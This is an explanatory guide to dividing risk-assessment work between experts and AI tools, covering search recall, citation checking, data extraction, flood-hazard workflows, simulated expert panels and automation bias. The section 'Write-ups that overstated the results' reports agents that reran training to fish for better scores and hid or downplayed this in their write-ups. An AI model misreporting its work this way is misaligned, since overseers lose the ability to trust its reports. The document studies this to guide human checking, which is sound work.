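1. *Fix the question and the inclusion rules before searching.* "Is the impurity safe?" gives nobody a way to decide which studies count. "What have Ames tests found for this impurity, or for chemicals with the same reactive group?" does. The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence's *CEESAT Overviews Version 2.1* (2025), a checklist for judging reviews, looks for a written protocol that predates the work. An AI also needs rules it can apply, as *ReviewPilot* (2026) points out, so "at least five bacterial strains" is better than "an adequate test".

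2. *Choose the collections.* The toxicologist should use at least two that cover different material, such as a public literature database and her company's own test reports.

3. *Test the search with studies known to matter.* She should also run it twice and reword the question slightly. The EPPI Centre's *Evaluating new LLM based tools* recommends checking whether results stay the same and whether minor changes in the input alter them substantially.

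4. *Read the decisive sources in full.* A source is decisive if the conclusion would change without it.

5. *Grade the quality of each source.* She should use the same form for every source, covering such matters as the purity of the sample, the doses and, in a regulatory submission, whether the comparison chemicals are close enough to support the claim. An AI can locate the relevant passages, but its verdicts vary. In one test on clinical trials that Macnamara (2026) cites, ChatGPT was right 57% of the time about whether the researchers had randomised properly and 97% of the time about whether clinicians knew who received the treatment.

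6. *Record every exclusion and the reason for it.* Reviewers in medicine follow a reporting standard called PRISMA for this. According to *ReviewPilot*, general research tools such as those in ChatGPT and Gemini do not.

7. *Search separately for contrary evidence.* A question about whether an impurity is harmless tends to bring up passages about harmlessness. A second search should ask for positive tests, DNA damage and tumours, and a different person should preferably write it.

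### Testing the search with known studies

For step 3, the toxicologist lists 20 published Ames studies that her search should find, runs the search and counts how many it returns. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the result relative recall in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*. The test takes little effort, but only one of the 100 systematic reviews from 2022 that they sampled mentioned such a check, as did one in 100 Cochrane protocols.

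Her search finds 17 of the 20, or 85%. With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. A search that really found 62% of relevant studies would return 17 or more of the 20 only 2.5% of the time, and one that really found 97% would return 17 or fewer equally rarely. Even if her search found all 20, the lower limit would be 83%, and she would need 36 out of 36 to raise it to 90%.

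She checks why the search missed three studies. Two use an old name for the chemical, so she adds that name to the search. The third is in a journal outside the collection, so she adds another collection. She then has to repeat the test with different studies, because she has revised the search to find these 20.

The interval allows for chance but not for a badly chosen list. Famous studies are easier to find than obscure ones, so a list written from memory will make the search look better than it is. The list should also exclude the papers that supplied the search terms. One good source is the studies included in earlier reviews, which Sampson, Zhang and colleagues used to validate search filters in medicine.

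This test is needed even when the vendor reports an average, because an average can hide complete failures. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested AI-built searches for 81 medical reviews. The searches found 62% of the target studies on average, but 35 found all of them and 18 found none. A better prompt for breaking down the question raised the average to 87% and reduced the complete failures to three. Checking each search against even a short list of known studies would have exposed those failures immediately.

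### What "no evidence found" permits her to conclude

The revised search returns no positive Ames test for the impurity. Let *p* be the chance, before searching, that somebody has published one, and let *s* be the share of relevant studies that the search finds. The chance that a positive test exists and the search missed it is then:

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

| Share of relevant studies found | Remaining chance, if 10% before | Remaining chance, if 40% before |
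|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 85% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 62% | 4% | 20% |
| 39.5% (Elicit's average in early 2025) | 6% | 29% |

When a search this good finds nothing, a published positive test is unlikely to exist for an obscure by-product that few people have had reason to test. But for a well-studied chemical with a suspicious structure, the chance that one exists can still be as high as one in five, so she should search again by other means.

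This calculation covers only whether a positive test has been published. If nobody has ever tested the impurity, even a perfect search will return nothing, whether or not the chemical is a mutagen. For such an impurity, an empty search hardly lowers the one-in-twelve risk that Amberg and colleagues' data showed after two negative predictions. She can write, "A search that found 17 of 20 known studies found no positive Ames test of this impurity." She should not write only that there is no evidence of mutagenicity, because readers may assume that somebody looked for it in a laboratory.

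### Whether the citations support the text

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web citations on 130 questions. Software then fetched each cited page, and a model judged whether it supported the sentence that cited it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest scorer, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest.

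More searching made the citations less reliable. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The citations still almost always linked to relevant pages, so a reviewer who only clicks on a few to see whether they look relevant can miss that the pages don't support the claims.

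Strict scoring may explain some of the failures. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant to cover. Other tests have given higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search. The same paper puts the share of invented web addresses at 3 to 13%. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, but even at 94% accuracy, a report with 30 citations would contain about two that fail.

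The toxicologist should therefore check every citation behind a decisive claim, and a random sample of the others. If she samples 20 citations from a long report and all of them support their claims, up to 14% of the rest could still fail to do so (at 95% confidence). Hirsch and colleagues found that some errors arise after retrieval, when AI agents combine each other's notes.

### Retracted papers

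A journal retracts an article when it no longer considers the findings reliable. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The articles had drawn wide attention, and the journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly classified 82 to 88% of them as not retracted. When they recognised a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reasons for it.

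Asking several models does not solve the problem, because all three gave the same wrong answer for 125 of the articles. The models raised false alarms in roughly one in a thousand answers about sound articles, so a warning is worth following up, but a missing warning is little evidence that an article is sound.

Thelwall tested models that ran offline. A model with web access can look up an article's status, but it may not do so. A drug company or nuclear operator that runs a model offline to protect confidential documents doesn't have this safeguard. In either case, the expert can look up each decisive article on the journal's website in a minute or two.

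### Copying data out of the studies

An AI may find the right study and still copy the wrong number from it. Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, compared eight models with human reviewers on 2,179 psychology studies. The models extracted 312,329 data points on 186 variables, such as the participants' age or the size of an effect. The researchers used several measures of accuracy:

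| Accuracy | Share of variables |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable on every measure | 20% |
| Acceptable on some measures only | 46% |
| Acceptable on every measure | 15% |
| High on every measure | 8% |
| Excellent on every measure | 12% |

Accuracy depended less on the model than on the variable being extracted. Models were better at describing a study's setting than at extracting the numbers needed to calculate its effect, and those numbers are usually what matter to a risk assessment. Models also did better when reviewers had defined the variables in more detail. The IPN, the German institute that led the research, also reports that results were more often accurate when several models agreed.

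Newer models have the same difficulty. Gulikers (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Extraction of Meta-Analytic Data from Scientific Papers*, tested four of them on 56 papers about social robots. On 17 papers, the models kept selecting the wrong experimental condition and had F1 scores of 40 to 48%. When a person specified which condition to use, the scores rose to 77 to 89%. Some of that gain came simply from the person doing part of the task. Still, it suggests a sensible division of work in which the toxicologist specifies "strain TA100, with liver enzymes, highest non-toxic dose" and the AI retrieves the number.

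*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, which covers a two-year programme in medicine, reports a more encouraging accuracy of 98 to 100% across 51,352 data points. But the AI's extractions were only 85 to 98% complete, and less so for studies with non-significant findings. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, likewise found that models were precise but often omitted key information. A reviewer who checks only the numbers in the table will miss these omissions, and if the gaps are in studies that found no effect, the table will exaggerate the risk.

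A low error rate across entries can also hide errors in a large share of the studies. In *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a review that used Elicit for first drafts, people disagreed with about 0.9% of the AI's entries, but those entries affected 3 of the 15 studies.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Gulikers found errors in the human record for eight studies, and the comparison by Jansen and colleagues treats the human data as correct, as Macnamara (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*. The eight models took less than an hour to do work that would take a person more than 6,500 hours. Macnamara's main concern is how the tool affects the person using it. An AI that merely highlights key passages may lead a reviewer to neglect the rest of the article. A reviewer may also believe she has considered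 everything about a study when the AI read only the main article and not its supplements or data files. For decisive sources, it is therefore safer to read the article and its supplements before looking at what the AI extracted.

### When sources conflict

Retrieved documents may contradict each other or what the model learned in training. In a 2024 paper, "ClashEval", Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models documents containing false information, such as altered drug doses. The models replaced their own correct answer with the false one more than 60% of the time. In "What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?", from the same year, Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models conflicting web pages on contested questions. The models favoured pages that closely matched the question and largely ignored whether a page cited scientific references.

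Those models are long obsolete, so the toxicologist should test her own system. She can choose a chemical she knows well, give the system a sound study with a positive result and a poor study with a negative one, and ask whether the chemical is a mutagen. A good answer reports both studies and explains why one deserves more weight. She should then swap the order of the studies and reword the poor one to resemble the question. If the system's verdict changes, she cannot rely on it to settle conflicts between studies.

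When she finds a real conflict, she should compare the conditions of the tests instead of counting how many are on each side:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Negative | Positive |
| Liver enzymes added | No | Yes |
| Purity of the sample | 99% | 92% |

If the liver enzymes explain the difference, both results are correct and the impurity is a mutagen. If the other 8% of the sample in test B caused the mutations, the impurity may be harmless. Repeating the test with enzymes and a pure sample would show which explanation is right. A summary that described the evidence as "mixed" would have given her no reason to order the repeat test.

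### The expert's own bias

When experts select the evidence by hand, their prejudices can influence what they include. A toxicologist who believes that an impurity is harmless can dismiss a contrary study as badly designed, define "close relative" narrowly enough to exclude it, or stop searching once she has found what she expected. She may do all this in good faith, and her file will look more thorough than the AI's answer did.

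Leaving the selection to the AI would not remove the bias, because the AI also selects studies when it ranks them, by rules that nobody wrote down. Lau and Golder found Elicit's choice of its 500 most relevant studies less transparent and less reproducible than a database search. The expert can at least make her choices visible by dating the protocol. If she starts to require five bacterial strains only after a positive test with four has turned up, a reviewer can see the change and ask about it. Rules set in advance can still be slanted, so somebody who expects the opposite result should read them before the search begins.

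The other safeguard is a second reviewer who applies the same rules without seeing the first reviewer's choices. To save time, Jansen and colleagues suggest calling in the second reviewer only when the first disagrees with most of the models. Macnamara objects that if the first reviewer also refined the models' instructions, their agreement may only reflect her view. Macnamara also objects that a person who sees only occasional disputes never gets to know the literature well enough to judge them. Bainbridge described a similar loss of practice in control rooms. When the decision is important, the second reviewer should go through all the documents.

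Two independent selections also make it possible to estimate how many relevant documents both people missed. Suppose the toxicologist and her colleague each select 20 documents, 15 of them the same, and they agree after discussion that all 25 are relevant. The colleague picked 15 of her 20, or 75%. If he found the same share of all the relevant documents, his 20 are 75% of about 27, so both people missed about two. The true number will be higher if they tend to overlook the same documents, as two people with the same training probably do.

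## Dividing the work between experts and AI agents

An AI agent, a system that carries out several steps by itself, can now attempt every step of an assessment, from proposing the question to searching for evidence and reviewing the draft. An organisation that uses agents this way needs a co-creation workflow, a procedure that sets out which steps the experts do, which the agents do, and what has to be right before the next step begins.

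### One hazard analysis in six steps

Suppose a company wants to store drums of a chemical in a warehouse beside a river. The chemical gives off toxic gas when it gets wet, so an analyst has to assess the flood hazard. She could divide the work like this:

| Step | What an agent can do | What the analyst supplies | Check before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Propose questions and ways for water to reach a drum | The harm, the time span and the acceptable risk | A colleague can name a result that would stop the project |
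| Evidence | Find and tabulate river records | Inclusion rules and unpublished records | The search finds the floods that local people remember |
| Modelling | Write, run and repair a flood simulation | Which processes it must include | The simulation reproduces a past flood that nobody used to tune it |
| Estimation | Run thousands of cases and calculate probabilities | Ranges for the inputs, and a list of what they omit | A log accounts for every run, including failed ones |
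| Drafting | Write the text and tables | Which findings matter most | Every number leads back to a run or a source |
| Review | List objections and repeat calculations | A judgement of which objections are fatal | The reviewer finds errors planted as a test |

A framing error is the hardest to catch later. Suppose the company asks whether a 100-year flood would reach the warehouse floor, which is 12.0 metres above the local reference level. Such a flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and the agent correctly calculates that it would peak at 11.7 metres, so the answer is no. But drums often sit for days in a loading bay at 11.2 metres, and the river has a 4% chance of reaching that level in any year. Over the 50 years the company plans to use the building, the chance of at least one flood in the loading bay is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%.

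The river records, the simulation and the text could all be correct and pass every check against the company's question. The analyst finds the problem by visiting the site and asking where the drums are held. She can also ask an agent for twenty ways water could reach a drum, which takes almost no effort, and cross out the absurd ones.

The log in the estimation step guards against the less obvious error of counting crashed simulations as years without flooding. Suppose the agent simulates 1,000 years of river flow. Water enters the loading bay in 40 of them, and the program crashes in another 30, all with extreme flows. With this error, the agent will report a 4% annual chance of flooding when the simulation supports something closer to 7%.

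### How errors accumulate

Each of the six steps contains smaller ones. A ten-step assessment in which each step goes right 95% of the time will be free of errors about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), assuming that errors are independent and nobody catches any. With 100 steps, each would have to go right 99.5% of the time to give the same 60%.

Real errors are rarely independent and tend to cluster in difficult assessments, so more of the other assessments have none. In the extreme case, where a single cause makes either all ten steps wrong or none, 95% of assessments are free of errors. Many errors are also harmless. The 60% figure is therefore a good reason to add checks to the chain, but it is a poor estimate of how often a particular team will be wrong.

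Now suppose a reviewer finds 80% of the errors in every step and somebody corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the whole chain is free of errors 90% of the time. If the reviewer examines only one of the ten steps, the error-free rate rises from 60% to 62%. A thorough check of the final calculation therefore does little to improve the assessment if nobody has examined the other nine steps.

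Adding a second reviewer helps only as far as that reviewer finds errors that the first one missed:

| Who reviews the ten steps | Errors that remain | Chance of an error-free chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 60% |
| One AI reviewer that finds 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Two such reviewers with unrelated blind spots | 4% | 98% |
| Two such reviewers, where the second finds a fifth of what the first missed | 16% | 92% |
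| One such reviewer, and a person who finds 50% of errors, whether or not the AI did | 10% | 95% |

The person in the last row is a much weaker reviewer than the second AI in the row above, but contributes more because the person's misses are independent of the first AI's.

Different AI systems can make many of the same errors. In Thelwall's test, all three models missed the same 125 of the 161 retracted articles. Given how many each model missed, all three would have missed about 100 of the same articles if their errors were unrelated, and about 132 if their errors overlapped completely.

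An AI reviewer may also rate AI work too highly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better work by people. It is better for the analyst to choose a second check that works differently from the first. For the flood simulation, she can use simple arithmetic, which does not share a language model's blind spots, to check that the water entering the area equals the water leaving plus the water that stays. If the totals do not match, something is wrong.

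### Agents that ran whole research projects

Several tests in 2026 gave agents an entire project. The projects were in AI research and office analysis, so the results apply to a flood study only by analogy, but the steps in the work are much the same.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computing power for each paper. The papers' original authors then graded the results from 1 to 6, as if for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

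The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every fault in their computing environment, although nine of eleven specialists surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. They began with sensible ideas, close to those of the original authors, but dropped them after tests that were too small to show whether they worked. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

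Anyone designing a review step can learn most from how the agents used criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, including that the agent had hand-picked its examples. But it listed these among many minor points, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They answered fundamental objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have returned to the design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

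An expert should therefore sort the objections before an agent responds to them, and send each fatal one back to the step where the error arose. If a reviewer objects that the flood study ignores the loading bay, the study needs a new question and a new simulation, not just a sentence about limitations.

The AI reviewer may be less reliable than its record suggests. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Before relying on such a reviewer, the analyst should test it on a sound assessment as well as a faulty one.

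Two projects are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. But when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly every failure recurred.

### Write-ups that overstated the results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a training method for language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

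The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance raise the score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented methods as new and useful when they did little or others had already published them.

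Luck inflates the best result from several runs, just as it inflates the top score in a candidate ranking. With ten runs, the inflation averages 1.5 standard deviations. A reader who sees only the best run cannot correct for this without knowing how many runs there were. The expert should take that number from the computer's log, not from the agent's summary.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their agents and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. If anything, the agents were quick to give up attractive claims. The difference may come from the goal, since Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were trying to satisfy a reviewer. In a safety assessment, "show that the risk is below the limit" similarly gives an agent a target to reach. "Estimate the risk" is a safer instruction, and the agent need not know the limit to follow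 it.

A misleading report can also be an honest mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This resembles the crashed flood simulation, except that the error was in the opposite direction.

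That experiment was part of a wider test of ordinary work at Epoch. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have sent back all of those tasks. The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

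In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked roughly the same on Epoch's index of general ability, so a company cannot use a general ranking to judge how useful an agent will be for its own work. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and fail to recognize which findings were important.

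### Teams that guided the AI

Agents that fall short alone may still do well under direction. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, ran a data science competition with 17 prediction problems from six industries. One problem was to predict which patients a hospital would readmit. The 29 teams could use any AI tools. Afterwards the researchers ran AI systems without human help on the same problems and worked out where each would have placed.

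A team that came *r*th among *n* entrants on a problem scored (*n* + 1 − *r*) / *n*, so fifth place among 20 earned 0.8. A team that skipped a problem scored 0. The researchers averaged the scores within each industry and then across the industries:

| Entrant | Overall score | Place among the 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind (agent) | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code (agent) | 0.458 | 10th |
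| Claude Opus 4.7, asked once for a program | 0.391 | 11th |
| Julius AI (agent) | 0.382 | 11th |
| Median team | 0.156 | – |

All three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the gap between 0.510 and 0.382 comes from the software around the model or from chance. MorphMind split the work into exploring the data, choosing a strategy, running it and interpreting the result, and Luo and colleagues think this split helped.

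Successful teams reported that they diagnosed what was wrong with a model themselves and had the AI carry out the repair. In the hospital problems, several compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which the data alone did not reveal. Some tested elaborate AI suggestions and rejected those that made predictions worse. Others chose a model with a slightly lower test score because they suspected that the top-scoring model had fitted noise in the data. Several teams had started with fully autonomous agents but dropped them because they were costly and hard to steer.

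This result fits the division of work in the flood example, but the ranking is weaker evidence than it appears. The organisers generated the data artificially and hid useful information in images and documents so that standard methods would do badly. The agents had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. The best of 29 teams is also a high standard of comparison. All three agents scored far above the median team, partly because many teams skipped problems.

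Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The competition cannot show that they outperform people alone, because every team was free to use AI and there was no comparison group without it. Teams also chose how to work, so those that kept diagnosis for themselves may have won because of that choice or because they had better data scientists.

### Simulated expert panels

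When data are scarce, assessors often ask a panel of specialists for estimates. A language model can now play the panel.

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model act as five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The simulated experts chose 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the speed of grid construction, and gave each three possible states. They then rated from −3 to +3 how strongly each state of one factor would hinder or help each state of another.

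For every judgement, each simulated expert had to take a position and give reasons. They had instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to end with a single score and a confidence level from 1 to 5. A confidence of 5 gave a standard deviation of 0.2 around the score, and a confidence of 1 gave 1.5. A program drew scores from these distributions to simulate 10,000 possible futures.

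A simulated panel is attractive because it saves experts many hours of work. Fifteen factors with three states each require 15 × 14 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 judgements, which would take a human panel 63 hours at two minutes each. The simulated panel also produces a transcript of more than 250,000 words, in which an expert can look up the reasons for any score and change the score if needed.

But the five voices come from one model, so their opinions are not independent. If each voice's typical error is 10 points and the errors are unrelated, the average of the five has a typical error of 4.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average's typical error is 9.6, barely better than a single voice's. Debate among the voices does not add knowledge that the model lacks. Ross and Ross mention giving each seat to a different AI model instead, which would help to the extent that the models make different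 errors.

The 10,000 runs do not make the result more certain either. They all rely on the model's own estimate of the uncertainty in its scores, so if that estimate was too low, it is too low in every run.

### How closely simulated experts track real ones

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) compared experts with language models to estimate how much AI helps criminals carry out cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one type of attack, discussed their differences and then estimated again. Language models playing experts went through a similar procedure.

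The questions followed a protocol that aims to reduce overconfidence. An expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and then their confidence that the truth lies between them (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

The simulated experts gave estimates close to those of the real experts for probabilities, such as the chance that one stage of an attack succeeds. They often gave much lower estimates of AI's effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their estimates of total risk were also lower, with a wider gap for more capable AI, and they expressed less uncertainty.

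Close agreement on some inputs is weak evidence that the total is right, because the inputs are multiplied. The risk is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance of success, times the damage. If a simulated panel agreed exactly on the chance of success but put the other three inputs 30% too low, its total would be 0.7³, or 34%, of the right figure. Understating uncertainty is just as dangerous when someone has to apply a limit. An estimated range of 1 to 2% would pass a 3% limit, even if a range that reflected the real uncertainty would be 0.5 to 4% and fail.

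Even perfect agreement would show only that the AI can stand in for that panel. Nobody knows the true values in these attack scenarios, so the nine experts' estimates can't be checked. The model learned from text that such experts write, so its estimates probably reflect any mistaken beliefs common in the profession. The simulated panel's lower figures could also be closer to the truth than the experts' figures. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

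The organiser can test accuracy by asking questions whose answers are already known. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights human experts by how they do on such questions. For an AI panel, the answers must not be in its training data, so the flood analyst could use unpublished readings from the company's river gauge. If the panel gives 90% ranges for 20 of those readings and only 11 fall inside, its ranges for the unknown quantities are too narrow as well.

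A specialist should also review the estimates, and the organiser can test that review with seeded errors, which are known mistakes included to see whether the reviewer finds them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with written reasons, three of them deliberately false, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging but easy to overrate, since a reviewer who finds only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

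### What repeated runs reveal

An agent can give different answers to the same request, because language models generate text partly at random and early words affect everything after them. Rerunning the agent takes little effort, and the spread of answers shows how much the result depends on chance.

Suppose the analyst runs an agent ten times on the same files to estimate the annual chance of flooding in the loading bay. Eight runs give 3.5 to 4.5%, and two give about 9%. She should compare the logs rather than average the estimates. She finds that the two high runs used a newspaper report of a flood in 1911, before the official records began, and the other eight did not. Repeating the estimate exposed a choice that was not mentioned in any single run, and she can now decide whether to trust the newspaper.

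If all ten runs had given 4%, she would have learned less than it seems, because runs can agree when they all share the same mistake, as can the members of an ensemble. Two agents might each be right 80% of the time. If one is right on 80% of its runs of every task, taking the majority answer from three runs raises its accuracy to about 90%. If the other gives the same answer every time it runs a task, and is right on four tasks out of five, repeating the runs does not improve its accuracy.

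The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed look more like the second kind, since they recurred with another company's model. Many of the worst errors in an assessment are probably of this kind too. For example, an agent given the wrong question will answer that question in every run.

To find such errors, the analyst has to change something between runs. She can reword the request, reverse the order of the files, remove the most influential document or use a different model. An irrelevant change, such as reordering the files, should not affect the answer, but a relevant one should. If she raises every recorded river level by half a metre and the flood estimate stays at 4%, the agent is not using the records.

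A record without failures is weak evidence of reliability unless it covers many runs. After ten runs with no failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and after 30 such runs it could be nearly 10%. The type of success rate a vendor reports also matters. An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs will succeed at least once in three tries 99% of the time, but on all three only 51% of the time. A company that will run the agent once per assessment needs the single-run success rate, which is 80% in this example.

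### How much to delegate

The case for delegating more is that agents can cover more sites and assess them more consistently. Suppose the company has 40 warehouses and the analyst has 100 hours. Working by hand, she might study five properly and judge the rest by their distance from the river. Agents could study all 40 by the same rules, leaving her two and a half hours to check each. They would not skip the dull sites or become more lenient late in the week. When a new flood record arrives, they could redo all 40 overnight.

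Agents are also improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional did. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Epoch has already handed basic chart-making over to agents, and Hong and colleagues removed it from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

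But consistency also means that if the agents' instructions omit loading bays, all 40 studies will omit them. An analyst who visits five sites will probably notice them at the first. She should therefore still do a few assessments from start to finish, on sites drawn at random. This also keeps her in practice, since Bainbridge worried that operators who only monitor would lose their skills.

There are two reasons to keep framing and assumptions with the expert. The first is that agents are currently bad at this work, as the project tests and the data science competition suggest, though better models may change that within a year. The second would remain even if models became more accurate. Choosing which harm to count, over how many years and against what limit is partly a choice about what matters, and somebody has to answer for that choice to the people who live downstream.

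It makes sense for a company to hand over a remaining step when the agent's work on past assessments has nearly always passed the check, and when checking takes much less effort than doing the work. Charts qualify because a bad one is obvious at a glance. A flood simulation can qualify if there is a past flood to test it against. A list of all the ways water could reach a drum does not qualify, because the analyst can find what is missing only by thinking through the site herself.

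## Keeping experts from deferring to the model by default

Handing steps to an AI agent is safe only if experts keep checking the results, but people tend to check less as a tool proves reliable. Suppose an AI tool checks a reactor application against 300 safety requirements, and the application fails 12 of them. The tool flags nine of the failures, along with six requirements that the application meets, and reports no problem with the other 285.

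The reviewer checks 20 of those 285 at random. Three of the 285 are failures, but her sample has an 80% chance of containing none of them. After a few applications like this, she concludes that the tool rarely misses a failure. She is right, since only about 1% of the items it passes are failures. If she then stops sampling, nobody will find the three in each application.

### Anchoring on the first answer

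People who see an answer before working out their own tend to start from it and adjust too little. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) studied how 1,339 Greek teachers corrected a wrong grade. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. That grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told about half the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had proposed the grade, and told the rest that an AI system had.

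The teachers could work out the fair grade from the list, yet on average they removed only part of the three-point error. The table shows how far their own grades were from the fair one:

| Proposed grade | Proposed by a colleague | Proposed by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The AI label made a clear difference only when the grade was too harsh. The raw gap for harsh grades is 14%, and Goulas and colleagues report 22% after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The difference for lenient grades could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, although they asked about such impressions only after the grading.

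If the same is true of technical work, a toxicologist might question a model's conclusion that an impurity is safe but accept a wrong conclusion that it is unsafe. Enthusiasm for AI does not prevent this either. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and the others are uncertain.

### A narrower search

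Once a tool has identified a likely problem, reviewers also search less widely for others. Stein calls this hypothesis narrowing.

Morey, Rayo and Woods report something similar in nursing in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten intensive-care cases each and rate their concern for every patient. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes pointing to relevant data, or with both.

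When the predictions were most accurate, participants separated emergencies from other patients 53 to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120% worse. A 100% drop means they could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger drop means they were more worried about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies. These figures come from the extremes of the AI's performance and mostly from students, so they do not describe typical ward work.

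Nurses working without AI had easily assessed some of the patients for whom the predictions were misleading. The participants had the knowledge to reject those predictions but did not use it. The notes made little difference. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, overwhelmed the notes.

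AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know the answer. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost never said that they did not know, even though the advice was usually wrong. A toxicologist orders a test when she does not know the answer, so she will order fewer tests if she stops noticing that she does not know.

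### Silence and fading checks

In the reactor example, the tool flagged nothing and the reviewer took that as evidence of safety. Radiologists in Germany's breast-screening programme could see whether an AI had tagged a scan "normal" before they opened it. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some read all the "normal" scans in a batch with the AI viewer, then switched to another viewer for the rest, partly because the two did not work well together. The programme found more cancers with the AI than without it, so this habit is not proof of harm. But seeing the tag first could influence how carefully a radiologist read the scan.

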